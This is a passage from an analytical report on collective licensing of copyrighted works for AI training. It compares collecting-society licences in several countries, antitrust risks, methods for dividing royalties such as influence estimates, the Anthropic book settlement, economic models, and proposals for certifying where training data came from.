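CCC's *AI Systems Training License* (2026), by contrast, describes a voluntary, non-exclusive licence to train on content that the customer already buys or subscribes to. The licence supplies no files, and it covers systems that serve people outside the company, such as customer portals, software for sale, and chatbots fine-tuned from another company's model. It would suit a manufacturer that subscribes to engineering journals much better than it would suit OpenAI, which would first have to acquire the millions of works it wanted to use.

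Denmark has gone further by using its extended licensing law. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Koda, the Danish music society, and the Danish publishers' association advised their members to opt out of the EU's exception for text and data mining. The national broadcaster DR and a large newspaper group opted out. After an opt-out, societies can license the mining, including through an extended licence. Denmark approved the text and image society Tekst & Node on 8 December 2025. Extended licences apply only within Denmark, so Tekst & Node's natural customers are companies that copy works there.

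### Music for training

The Swedish society STIM launched its AI licence in September 2025 on behalf of about 100,000 music creators. In Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's first AI license*, STIM says it kept the repertoire "deliberately limited" to test the scheme in a controlled setting. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs.

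Under Stim's *License for AI services*, developers pay a fee based on the number of works they use and the size of their business, plus a share of revenue from the model and the music it produces. They must also use an approved attribution provider, a company that estimates which works influenced each output. The software of the preferred provider, Sureel, has to run while the model trains, so *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* concludes that the licence can't help songwriters collect from Suno and Udio, which trained their models without that software. The basic licence doesn't cover large advertising campaigns, television, radio or film, which need separate agreements.

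GEMA published its model a year earlier, in September 2024. Under this model, the provider of a music generator would pay GEMA 30 percent of its net income, plus a further share when people later use the generated music. The price therefore depends on the provider's success, and GEMA does not have to prove which songs were used in training.

In July 2026 GEMA also began offering a ready-made product, "PLAI by GEMA". JASRAC's *海外の著作権管理団体等の生成AIに関する取り組み*, the Japanese music society's list of its foreign counterparts' AI initiatives, describes it as a training dataset of audio files and metadata. GEMA has cleared the rights in both the songs and the recordings. With an ordinary licence from a songwriters' society, the developer would have to approach the record companies itself.

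### Websites

Most websites have no national collecting society to represent them. The RSL Collective, a non-profit named after the Really Simple Licensing standard, set out in September 2025 to do for web publishers what ASCAP does for songwriters. It renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) in November 2026. Publishers can join at no cost and leave after a month, and the collective plans to keep a percentage of whatever it collects. John Boyden, its head of partnerships, says most publishers receive "effectively zero" from AI companies (Veseling, 2026, *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*).

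Publisher participation has grown quickly. The collective had about 50 partners soon after its launch, and Schwartz (2026), in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*, reports that more than 3,000 brands, content owners and platforms backed its November relaunch. Its first commercial licensee is Yahoo Scout, an AI search tool. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to its revenue, though neither party has disclosed the sum. The ILC's co-founder Doug Leeds says the percentage rises as a licensee's revenue grows, so a new company pays a smaller share.

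Under RSL Collective's *Collective License*, even the training licence pays site owners only when an AI application uses their content to generate a result. A search tool can record which pages it fetched for an answer, but a model trained on a billion pages has no record of which ones it drew on. That is probably one reason why the first paying customer does retrieval. Site owners can also ask for a link back instead of money.

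| Licence | Who gives the mandate | Uses covered | How the price works | Named licensees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLA, UK | Publishers and authors who opt in | Training, fine-tuning and retrieval, text only | Tailored to the customer, unpublished | None |
| CCC training licence, US | Participating owners | Training for systems that serve outsiders | Unpublished | None |
| Tekst & Node, Denmark | Members, plus non-members under the extended licence | Text and data mining that owners have reserved | By agreement | None |
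| STIM, Sweden | Its members, for a limited repertoire | Training and the resulting music service | Fee plus a share of revenue | Songfox |
| GEMA, Germany | Members with AI agreements | Generative music services | 30 percent of net income, plus later uses | None |
| ILC (formerly RSL Collective) | Any website owner that joins | Training and retrieval | Percentage that rises with revenue | Yahoo Scout |

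### Which developers have signed

The announcements for these licences do not name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta as a buyer. Songfox is small. Yahoo was among the RSL Collective's founding participants, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*, so it had an interest in showing that the scheme could work, and its purchase is weaker evidence of what an unconnected developer would do. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, offers its members a similar opt-in licence with ProRata.ai, which also runs an answer engine.

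Collecting societies' licensing for AI training also "remains rare" across the EU, according to a 2025 EU Council questionnaire to member states cited by the Kluwer Copyright Blog. Finland's Kopiosto (2026) says owners still have significant difficulty enforcing their rights against AI systems.

Music societies are trying to make it riskier for AI companies to refuse a licence. GEMA sued OpenAI and Suno, Koda sued Suno in November 2025, and Canada's SOCAN did the same in September 2026. These lawsuits may lead more companies to buy licences than improving the licences would.

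### Owners who never joined

Spain abandoned an attempt to introduce extended licences, which seem an obvious way to make up for a small repertoire. In November 2024 its culture ministry published a draft decree that would have let societies grant extended licences for training general-purpose AI models. The ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025 after protests from creators' organisations. Many of the people it was supposed to pay saw it as a way of handing over their work without asking them. SGAE's scandals probably added to the opposition, although the decree was not limited to music.

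EU law strengthens the objection, because owners who don't want their work used for AI may have to opt out twice. If an illustrator who belongs to no society opts out of the mining exception, a developer needs permission to use her pictures, but an extended licence could give that permission on her behalf. She would then have to find the society and opt out of the licence too. An illustrator who wants to be paid would need to opt out of the exception but stay in the licence.

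A legislature could prevent this by treating a reservation against mining as a refusal of the extended licence too. That would protect the owner but remove much of the licence's repertoire, because reserved works are the ones a developer needs permission to mine. Denmark's approach may work better because the main owners' organisations coordinated the opt-outs and support licensing, though there are no results to judge it by.

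### Can a society license what the law already allows?

In April 2025 the music societies of Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden adopted joint principles on AI. Teosto's *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI* (2025) lists training, running the AI service, and using what it produces as stages that need licences. Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI* even claims that developing and selling any AI model requires agreements with owners.

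*Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) challenges that practice. Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's finance ministry, accepts that a developer needs permission to include protected works in an AI system's output. But no one needs permission for a use that an exception clearly covers, and Still asks whether Nordic societies break the EU's 2014 directive, which requires them to negotiate in good faith, when they sell licences for such uses. For example, a Finnish bank that buys the right to analyse reports may be paying for a permission the law already gives it, if it obtained the reports lawfully and their owners reserved no rights.

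Still's objection is sound for mining that the exceptions plainly cover. It is less conclusive for training generative models, because the scope of the exception remained uncertain even after Advocate General Szpunar's opinion. A collecting society could reduce the problem by licensing only reserved works, or by telling customers which part of the fee pays for legal certainty.

A society's existing mandate from its members may also not cover AI training. A songwriter who joined in 1995 authorised the society to license concerts and recordings, and might reasonably deny that this extended to AI training. GEMA dealt with this by having its members sign supplementary agreements. STIM's limited repertoire avoids part of the problem. Societies that rely on old mandates risk a member challenging the licence after a developer has paid for it, which is one reason CLA's indemnity is useful.

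### Do societies exchange AI rights?

No two collecting societies seem to have a reciprocal agreement to license each other's works for AI training. JASRAC's list, which runs to September 2026, includes lawsuits, surveys, statements of principle, STIM's licence and GEMA's dataset, but no such agreement. The closest things are the Nordic principles, under which each society still issues its own licences, and the Paris Commitment, international guidelines on generative AI that CISAC adopted in June 2026.

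The existing contracts between societies are a poor substitute. CISAC's model contract covers new technologies, but only as means of performing music in public, whereas training involves copying it. Contracts for recording rights do concern copying, so a society might argue that they extend to training. That would depend on the wording of each contract and on whether the foreign society's members had authorised training, since a society can't pass on a mandate it doesn't have.

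Territory is a harder problem. GEMA usually licenses French songs in Germany. A developer that copies those songs in Oregon needs the American rights, which SACEM would have entrusted to American partners, if to anyone. The developer might then sell the model in Germany, where the Munich court treats a model that has memorised a song as a copy of it. A reciprocal agreement for AI would have to specify whether the place of training, the place of sale or the developer's home decides which society may license it. The Santiago Agreement chose the customer's home society for online music, and the European Commission objected that this left customers no choice of society.

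The ILC avoids the problem by signing up publishers in any country directly, much as BIEM's central office once managed recording rights for several countries. ILC members can set their own geographical limits. Direct membership is practical for a newspaper with a legal department, but less so for a novelist in Senegal who has never heard of the ILC, an American non-profit.

### Bargaining jointly with a few developers

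RSL Collective's *Collective Representation for the Internet* explains the appeal of pooling rights into "a single, indispensable offering". Competition authorities worry most about offerings that buyers can't do without. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* accordingly lists antitrust among the legal risks, along with doubts about whether RSL's terms are enforceable.

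Copyright owners' freedom to license their works separately helped ASCAP and BMI defend the blanket licence in court. The ILC, CLA and CCC all leave their members that freedom. How much it restrains the price of a collective licence depends on the size of the owners.

Suppose a developer needs text from any 60 of 100 similar newspapers, each willing to accept €10,000, and each separate negotiation costs the developer €5,000. It can license the text directly for €900,000, so a collective representing all 100 can't charge much more than that. Now suppose it needs text from 60,000 small websites, each willing to accept €50. Direct deals would cost €303 million, nearly all of it for negotiation. A collective could avoid most of that cost, but its members' freedom to sell separately would no longer limit its price in practice. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule against exclusive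 mandates isn't enough to keep prices in check. Small owners need collective licensing most, and when a collective represents them, someone outside it should be able to correct the price.

The rate court is a check on ASCAP, and in Britain the Copyright Tribunal can review a licensing body's terms. The ILC has neither a rate court nor a decree obliging it to license every developer that asks. This hardly matters while it has one commercial licensee and developers can ignore it, but it would matter a great deal if courts ruled that training needs a licence and the collective signed up most of the web.

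Publishers can reply that buyers hold the real market power. Cafés number in the tens of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a small publisher that refuses their terms has no comparable alternative. This argument makes good economic sense. If a few buyers have pushed prices below the competitive level, sellers who bargain together may bring them closer to it. But American antitrust law has no general exemption for this, and the same collective would set prices for start-ups with no buying power. The ILC's rising percentage partly addresses the concern about start-ups, though a large developer could object that it pays a higher rate for the same works.

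Extended licences make the competition problem worse because the pool also includes, by law, the rights of owners who have not joined the collecting society. Axhamn (2025), in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*, treats competition law as one of the main challenges to using these licences for machine learning.

Some large publishers have chosen a looser form of cooperation. SPUR, a coalition founded by the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian and other British news organisations, develops technical standards and a licensing framework that its members can use in their own dealings with AI companies. The Reuters Institute stresses that SPUR is not a collective. The New York Times joined in October 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Agreeing on how to describe and measure the use of content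 is less risky than agreeing on a price, as long as the framework does not become a shared tariff.

### What the direct deals leave behind

Large publishers keep signing direct deals. In late November 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement between the two companies. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists Reach and CNN among Google's newest AI partners, while USA Today's owner, which supports the RSL scheme, is suing OpenAI. CLA's representative told the UK Parliament that such deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers, and that many creators can't yet enter the market.

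CLA intends its licence to complement direct deals, and CLA's *Generative AI Solution* tells publishers they can pursue both. That makes joining easy, but it can leave the society with little to sell. Suppose ten publishers have archives worth €1 million each to a developer, and ninety have archives worth €10,000 each. The archives are worth €10.9 million in total. If the ten sell directly, the society is left with €900,000 worth of works, or 8 percent, and still has to identify and pay 90 of the 100 owners. Some of RSL's best-known supporters, including Reddit and the Associated Press, already have direct deals with OpenAI, so OpenAI has less reason to buy from the collective.

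Direct licensing deals are also moving away from training. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, explains why in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). If large publishers now mainly sell access for AI answers, collective licences for training are entering a market that even the strongest sellers are leaving. Small owners may also do better selling access for answers, because a search tool has to keep fetching new pages, whereas a developer that has trained on an old article may never need to copy it again.

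Music societies are in a stronger position, since many songs have several owners. Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* describes Universal's licensing of recordings and songs to Udio, and Warner's deal with Suno covers the compositions of artists who opt in. But neither company can license the share of a co-writer signed to someone else. If today's catalogues overlap as much as the one CELAS licensed in 2009, even a developer that signs with every major publisher will have gaps that a society can fill. A newspaper normally owns its articles outright, so a developer that buys its archive directly has no other shares to clear.

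## Pricing training data and dividing the money

Once a developer agrees to pay, a collecting society still has to divide the money among the owners. Music societies count or sample plays and pay in proportion. A society could also count uses in training, because a developer can keep a list of the files it copies. But a training run typically goes through each text once or a few times, whether it is a novel or a recipe, so the count would hardly distinguish one work from another.

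Owners care more about how their work affects the model's later output, and nobody can observe that effect the way an inspector can hear a song in a bar. A chatbot's answer about divorce law may draw on a textbook, a few hundred forum posts and patterns of English learned from everything else. The developer has no log showing which of them mattered.

The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025) concludes in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that an ASCAP for language models would fail because it couldn't tie payment to use. It would pay the large owners who already have deals and almost nobody else, and would work more like a tax than a licence. He is right that nobody can reliably trace the use. But music societies have always relied partly on rough substitutes for counting uses, so the strength of his objection depends on how bad the substitutes are.

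### Dividing by works, words or sales

Suppose a society has $10,000 to divide among three owners. A novelist has written one book of 100,000 words, which brings in $30,000 a year. A local news site has published 500 articles, 300,000 words in all, and earns $70,000. A member of a gardening forum has written 499 posts, 100,000 words in all, and earns nothing from them.

| Rule | Novelist | News site | Forum writer |
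|---|---|---|---|
| Equally per work | $10 | $5,000 | $4,990 |
| By number of words | $2,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| By revenue elsewhere | $3,000 | $7,000 | $0 |

Paying the same amount for each work requires the least information, but someone has to decide what counts as one work. If the society treated each of the novel's 40 chapters as a work, the novelist would receive $385 instead of $10. The rule makes the most sense when the works are alike, as in a scheme that covers only books.

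Paying by the word avoids that problem but rewards length, so a poet would get almost nothing. Owners could also pad their sites with machine-written text, which costs almost nothing to produce, and the society would still need inspectors.

The money could also be divided by each work's revenue, which is harder to fake. Stephens, in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, a blog post in favour of licensing, notes that a U.S. Copyright Office paper suggested revenue as a rough proxy for a work's value. But sales reflect what readers will pay for, which may be very different from what a model learns from. A repair manual that sold 200 copies might teach a model more than a bestseller. Dividing by revenue also pays nothing for free web pages, which make up much of the training data, and pays most to the owners best able to license directly.

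A society could first split its revenue between books, news and forums, then use a different rule within each category, as music societies do when they distribute television money separately. The three rules would then do less damage, but members would have to agree on each category's share without a measurement to settle the question. ASCAP's members argued for decades over a similar question, the value of a symphony.

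### Estimating a work's influence

Measuring how much each work affects the model's answers would settle it, at least in principle. The influence of work *i* on an answer is

log *p*(answer, after training on everything) − log *p*(answer, after training on everything except *i*)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. If the probability is 0.020 with a certain book in the training data and 0.016 without it, the book's influence is log 1.25, or about 0.22. A negative number means that the book made the answer less likely.

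Finding these numbers directly would mean training a new model for every work left out. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model:

1. Take the answer and calculate, for every weight in the model, how a tiny change in that weight would alter the answer's probability. Call this list of numbers *a*.
2. Do the same for the training work. This list, *bᵢ*, gives the direction in which training on the work pushed each weight.
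3. Measure how firmly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place. A table called *H* records this for every pair of weights.
4. Combine them. With *n* works in the training data, the influence is roughly *a*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*bᵢ* / *n*.

In a model with two weights, where *a* is (2, 1) and *bᵢ* is (3, −1), multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 6 − 1 = 5. This sum, which leaves out the effect of the other data, suggests that the work helped the answer a lot. If the other data holds the weights with a firmness of 2 and 0.5, dividing each product by the matching firmness gives 6/2 − 1/0.5 = 3 − 2 = 1, a much smaller effect. The last step divides this result by *n*.

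A model with a billion weights has an *H* with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to calculate, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training had converged and that removing the work would barely change the weights, and neither assumption is quite true of large models.

A different problem arises when works overlap. If two newspapers carry the same report and a model needs only one copy to learn the story, removing either copy changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, even though the model wouldn't learn the story if both were removed. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a work's contribution over every order in which the data could have arrived. Each newspaper contributes the whole story in the half of the orders where it comes first and nothing in the rest, so each gets half the credit. An exact calculation needs a model for every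 possible combination of owners, which is more than a billion models for 30 owners.

The overlap also matters for Sag's argument that a single work adds approximately nothing to a corpus of trillions of tokens, so a developer has no reason to negotiate with its owner. This explains well why small owners don't get deals, but it doesn't mean their works are worth nothing together. A café pays for a blanket licence even though it wouldn't miss any one song.

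The simplest method, text similarity, uses software to search the training data for passages that resemble the model's answer. This can catch near-copies, but a resemblance doesn't prove that the model learned from that passage, and a writer may influence the answer's style without leaving matching words.

Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* and describe the problem as "still largely unsolved". Besides the technical difficulties, an outsider can't trace anything without knowing what the developer trained on, and commercial developers don't disclose that in detail. Wührl and colleagues also doubt that one method could serve every purpose. Matching text may trace some facts to a source, for instance, but it won't work for stylistic features in fiction.

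STIM's licence already relies on estimates of this kind for music, and a songwriter would have trouble contesting one. A society can check a radio sample against a station's full log, but the only real test of an influence estimate is to retrain the model without the song, which is feasible for small models but not for the largest. Influence estimates may still become useful for dividing money between broad categories, where errors on individual works partly cancel out, but they are not ready to be used for paying individuals when the model is large. Wührl and colleagues point out that some payments could be made under blanket licences, without fine-grained attribution.

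### Ten dollars a work

Suppose a developer pays $100 million for a licence covering 10 million works. An equal split allocates $10 to each work before costs, and whether any of it reaches the owner depends on how hard the owner is to find.

Paying owners who have already signed up costs little. According to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*, Britain's PLS keeps a little over 5 percent of the money it handles for publishers.

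Paying copyright owners costs more when they are not already members of a collecting society. Anthropic's settlement with book authors gives a rough idea of how much. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the administrator's costs at about $15 million. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 possible owners, so it will spend about $25 on each.

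At that price, a society would spend $25 to give $10 to an owner with one work. An owner with three works would be due $30, slightly more than the cost of paying them. A publisher with 10,000 works would receive $100,000 at the same $25 cost to the society. If the 10 million works belonged to 5 million people, reaching them all would cost $125 million, more than the whole pot.

Administrative costs of 15 percent are ordinary for a music society. For the cost of paying an owner with one work to fall to 15 percent of the payment, the payment would have to be about $167 and the total fund about $1.7 billion.

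An annual licence improves these figures because the society has to find each owner only once. Over ten years, the same owner would be due $100 against a search cost of $25, plus the smaller cost of sending the money each year. But the number of works could be far larger. If a billion web pages shared the money, each would earn 10 cents, and it is hard to imagine a search cheap enough to justify paying that out.

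### What Anthropic paid

The court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 listed books, or $3,109 each ("approximately $3,000" in the court's words). The lawyers get about $101.5 million, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). Subtracting that and the administrator's costs leaves roughly $2,870 per book, before smaller expenses. By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3 percent. If the money for unclaimed books goes to the other claimants, as the parties expect when practical, the payment would be about $3,140 per claimed book. Authors share this with their publishers, either by a default split or as their contracts provide.

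Fees and administration take about 8 percent of the fund, which compares well with an established music society. The percentage is low mostly because the payment per book is large. If the same books had earned $10 each, the fund would have been $4.8 million, and administration alone would have cost three times that amount.

The owners were also unusually easy to find. Every book on the list was registered with the U.S. Copyright Office and had either an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. More than 170 publishers and several authors' groups supplied contact details, and the administrator also used Copyright Office records and commercial book data. For 99.5 percent of the works, the administrator sent a notice that was not returned as undeliverable. Blog posts have no comparable records.

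Limiting the list to registered books left out most of the pirated copies. Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million of them, according to Samuelson's lecture slides *Generative AI* (2025), so the list amounts to about 7 percent of that number. Some of the others were probably duplicates. The registration rule also fits badly with the Berne Convention, under which protection is automatic. American law requires registration for the fixed damages that gave the case its value, but a foreign publisher may never have had a reason to register. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Newton Compton, objected to the limits of the list, and the court overruled them, reasoning that owners of other books keep their right to sue. An author living in Mexico told the court that she couldn't understand the notice, which came without a Spanish translation, and the court let her opt out late.

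The $3,000 per book is a poor guide to the price of training data. After the judge's fair use ruling, the remaining claim concerned the pirated copies, not training, although Associated Press (2026) reported the money as payment for using pirated books to train Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic also told the court that the pirated collections were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The payment is about four times the $750 minimum that American law sets for ordinary infringement, and it settles only past conduct, so Anthropic gets no licence for future use of the books. It is closer to a fine shared among the victims than to a licence fee. The settlement does show that a private administrator can find and pay the owners of nearly half a million books when the payment for each is a few thousand dollars.

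### Samuelson's objections and the replies

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, has made the fullest case that collective licensing for AI training isn't feasible, in a 2026 paper in PNAS. According to *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to that issue's papers on law and AI, she finds the transaction costs prohibitive. In their summary, large publishers may be able to negotiate licences, but individual authors can't without some intervention.

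Samuelson explained her reasons in a November 2025 talk, transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026). She finds the idea attractive and thinks the owners "have a point", but doesn't see how to put it into practice.

She starts with ownership. Nearly everyone who has posted online has written training data, and little information exists about who owns what. Even for books, a contract signed before anyone thought of AI may not settle whether the author or the publisher holds the training rights, so someone might have to read every contract.

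The Anthropic settlement handles the division of money for books fairly well. A default split avoids the need to read most contracts, and a special master (an official the court appoints) decides the remaining disputes. The settlement doesn't help with the rest of the web, where ownership can be unclear even when the content is all on one site. Reddit, for example, doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, as Sag notes.

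Samuelson also thinks developers want data more than rights. They sign with publishers because publishers have files to hand over and collecting societies usually don't. This seems right, and the societies' behaviour supports it, since GEMA now sells a ready-made dataset and PLS plans a store. Sag adds that even big publishers have too little data. He calculates that the New York Times, at its present rate, would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens behind Meta's Llama 3 model. That implies the paper publishes roughly 100,000 words a day, which is plausible for a large newspaper.

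She also objects that owners who agree on a price may need an exemption from antitrust law, and that new developers would have to pay for what the established ones took for free. She considers Congress too dysfunctional to pass a compulsory licence, and notes that earlier American attempts at large collective schemes failed. In one of them, Google would have paid $60 per book to settle a lawsuit over its scanning of library books. It would also have sold access to the books and given 63 percent of the revenue to a registry for owners, but the court rejected the deal.

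Non-exclusive mandates, which leave owners free to license their work directly, helped ASCAP and BMI under antitrust law, though they protect buyers less when the owners are small. A fee for each new training run would favour developers that trained their models years ago, whereas a fee on current revenue would fall on them as well as on newcomers.

In a 2025 reply to an earlier article, Stephens observes that no single licence covers everything in any field today. Canada's Copyright Board lists 36 collecting societies, and businesses cope with that. He expects AI licences to become as ordinary as music licences, and the societies and start-ups with the broadest coverage to drive out the others. Gervais and Finlay likewise call collecting societies "uniquely equipped" to help copyright owners earn money from their rights.

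The objection about small payments still stands. Samuelson doubted that getting "$0.50 to everybody or even $50" would be worth the expense, and she warns in her slides that transaction costs would probably swamp the payouts. The arithmetic above supports her for anyone who owns only a work or two and hasn't joined a society. Advocates tend to answer that the society bears the search costs instead of the developer. It does, but it then deducts them from the owners' money. Stephens himself accepts that expenses must not exceed what small owners earn.

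A society could pay only those who come forward, and set a minimum payment. That would keep costs low, but the fees for everyone else's work would go to the members, who are mostly professionals. This arrangement might be defensible if the society charged only for its members' works, or spent the surplus on grants open to everyone. If it charged for the whole web and paid the publishers, Sag's comparison with a tax would be fair.

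Small payments help a compulsory licence pass one part of the Berne Convention's three-step test. The Kluwer Copyright Blog argues that the training revenue from any single work is probably too small to affect that work's normal exploitation, as long as the licence covers only the copying.

### Economic models of paying creators

Economists have tried to work out which arrangement would leave society best off. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, starts from the view that copyright exists to encourage new work, not to pay for old work. AI needs new, good material, but he cites evidence that creators produce less once they learn developers are training on their work.

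His model follows the money round a loop. Data makes AI more valuable, developers charge users for it, part of the revenue goes into a royalty pool, and the pool, after administrative costs, pays for new works that become data in turn. He finds that users bear most of the cost of royalties through higher prices, so he judges each policy largely by its effect on them. He compares four:

- **A free exception.** Developers get broad access, but nothing pays for new work.
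- **An exception with an opt-out,** which is roughly the EU's present rule. Nothing pays for new work here either, and the data shrinks as owners leave. He ranks this last.
- **A licensing market.** Owners who license get paid, but negotiation is expensive and developers end up with the works of a few large sellers.
- **A compulsory licence at a rate set by an independent authority.** Developers can use everything, and royalties pay for new work. This comes out best under most of the assumptions he tries.

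Peukert has put the model on a public website where anyone can change the assumptions. He admits large gaps in the data, including how training data turns into value. The assumption about administrative costs matters most here. The compulsory licence comes out ahead if those costs are low, and he prefers automated payment, calling collecting societies second best. If each search cost $25 and each payment $10, no money would be left in the pool to encourage anyone.

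His view of copyright's purpose suggests a way around this, though many authors would hate it. If the aim is to encourage new work, the pool could pay only for works published since the last payment. Suppose a million of the 10 million works are new. Each would earn $100 instead of $10, and their owners would be easier to find because they are still writing. The owners of the other 9 million would get nothing for works that developers had already used.

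In *Market Design for AI*, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) object to the usual framing of the choice as one between free training for all and strong property rights. They use game theory, which models how people act when each one's best move depends on what the others do, to look for a market that keeps AI improving and still gives people a reason to make good work.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace such as Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, which sells creators' pictures alongside pictures from an AI trained on them. In the model, customers' tastes vary along a line between two creators, one better than the other. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for the AI's, and a creator who leaves the platform withdraws her training data.

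The numbers in this example are invented but follow the model's rules. A hundred customers are spread evenly along the line. The weaker creator's picture is worth $40 to a customer whose taste it fits exactly, and the stronger creator's is worth $80. Each creator's picture loses $1 in value for each step a customer is from that exact fit. The AI's picture is worth $70 to every customer. Creators keep half of the revenue from their own sales, and the weaker one needs $150 to stay. With compensation, the two creators also share half of the AI revenue equally.

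| | No payment for training data | Payment for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $30 | $75 |
| Price of an AI picture | $70 | $70 |
| Sales: weaker creator, stronger creator, AI | 10, 50, 40 | 0, 5, 95 |
| Weaker creator's income | $150 | $1,663 |
| Stronger creator's income | $750 | $1,850 |
| Platform's income | $3,700 | $3,513 |
| Customers' gain above the price they pay | $1,300 | $13 |

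Without compensation, the platform must keep the creators' price at $30. At a higher price, the weaker creator would earn less than $150 and leave, and the AI would get worse. Once AI revenue covers her costs, the platform can raise the price and steer customers to the AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. The weaker creator then sells nothing but earns eleven times as much. Total surplus rises, but customers lose nearly everything they had gained. The platform earns slightly less, so it wouldn't pay compensation unless the law required it. Luo and colleagues find that the gap widens as AI improves, until the AI serves the whole market.

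This result depends on one company both setting the price of human work and selling AI work alongside it. A chatbot developer doesn't set the price of novels, so the model has little bearing on a licence like CLA's. It fits picture libraries better, and perhaps any music service that began selling both songwriters' recordings and generated songs.

Whether the weaker creator stays also depends on how the platform divides the money. Equal shares keep her on the platform even if her pictures improve the AI very little. Luo and colleagues then tried weighting payments by how much each creator's pictures improved the AI. When the weaker creator's pictures added little, her payment could be too small to cover her costs, and she might leave.

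## Could an industry body certify where training data came from?

Dividing payments for training data fairly requires a record of the works each developer used, and developers keep those records private. An industry body could check the records without publishing them, then certify where the data came from and whether the owners or the law had allowed its use. Unlike a collecting society, it would not license works or collect royalties.

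### What a provenance record has to contain

A provenance record documents how a work got from its owner to a model. For example, it could document that a crawler copied a picture from a photographer's website into a public dataset, and that a company then trained an image generator on that dataset.

| Field | Entry for the heron picture |
|---|---|
| Source | The web address, the date of copying and a checksum of the file |
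| Rights | The photographer's name and any licence she attached |
| Consent | Whether she allowed AI training, refused it or never mentioned it, and where |
| Changes | Cropped to a square and given a new caption, with the name of the software |
| Use | Which models trained on the picture, and when |

A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if even one pixel does. Without one, a record can point to the wrong picture. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions that does not include the images. In a portion with 12.8 million entries, only 9.8 million images could still be downloaded. Whoever controls an address can also replace the picture, so two companies using the same dataset may train on different images.

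Good formats for these records already exist. *SetGo* (2026) describes software for scientific datasets that stores checksums, lists each processing step with its inputs and outputs, and links datasets to the models that used them. According to the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, a group of companies has written a cross-industry specification, which is going through the standards body OASIS.

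It is much harder to find out what to write in the fields. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, tried to do this for 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70 percent of them. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, 66 percent of the licences they checked were listed in a different category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. The researchers traced many missing licences by hand, but about 30 percent of the datasets still had none. These were well-known datasets with identifiable authors, so licensing information for ordinary web pages is likely to be worse.

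The Initiative extended its work to other media in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024). *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, used the Initiative's tools to select datasets.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, examined 1,015 datasets under three common licences that let anyone reuse a work if they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. The licence text was missing from 96.5 percent of the datasets, and only 2.3 percent, or about 23, had both the text and the notice. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, only 28 percent kept the notice.

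Much of this is clerical error, since someone who labels a dataset as free to reuse probably means it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), by the same researchers, reports a more serious problem. When programmers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive licence terms with permissive ones in 35.5 percent of cases. A certifier that relied on the application's label would therefore often be wrong about the model's terms.

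### How a certifying body would work

A body modelled on the music system would need owners to register their works and state whether developers may train on them, and developers to declare what they had used. It would then audit the declarations, penalise false ones, and arrange for similar bodies abroad to accept its certificates. Some version of most of these steps already exists, but no organisation carries out all of them.

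### Registering works and owners' wishes

Music societies identify songs and their owners with shared codes and databases. Most web content lacks these, so its owners state their wishes wherever they can. Lee and colleagues searched for copyright notices in captions, in the pictures themselves and in the hidden data that cameras attach to files, and found little overlap between the three. They estimate that about 122 million of CommonPool's English-captioned pictures carry some notice. About 60 percent of the pictures from the 50 largest sites came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

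Software also detects some of these signals poorly. The researchers tested four watermark detectors on 955 web pictures they labelled by hand. The most accurate detector found 59 percent of the watermarked pictures, and about half of the pictures it flagged had no watermark.

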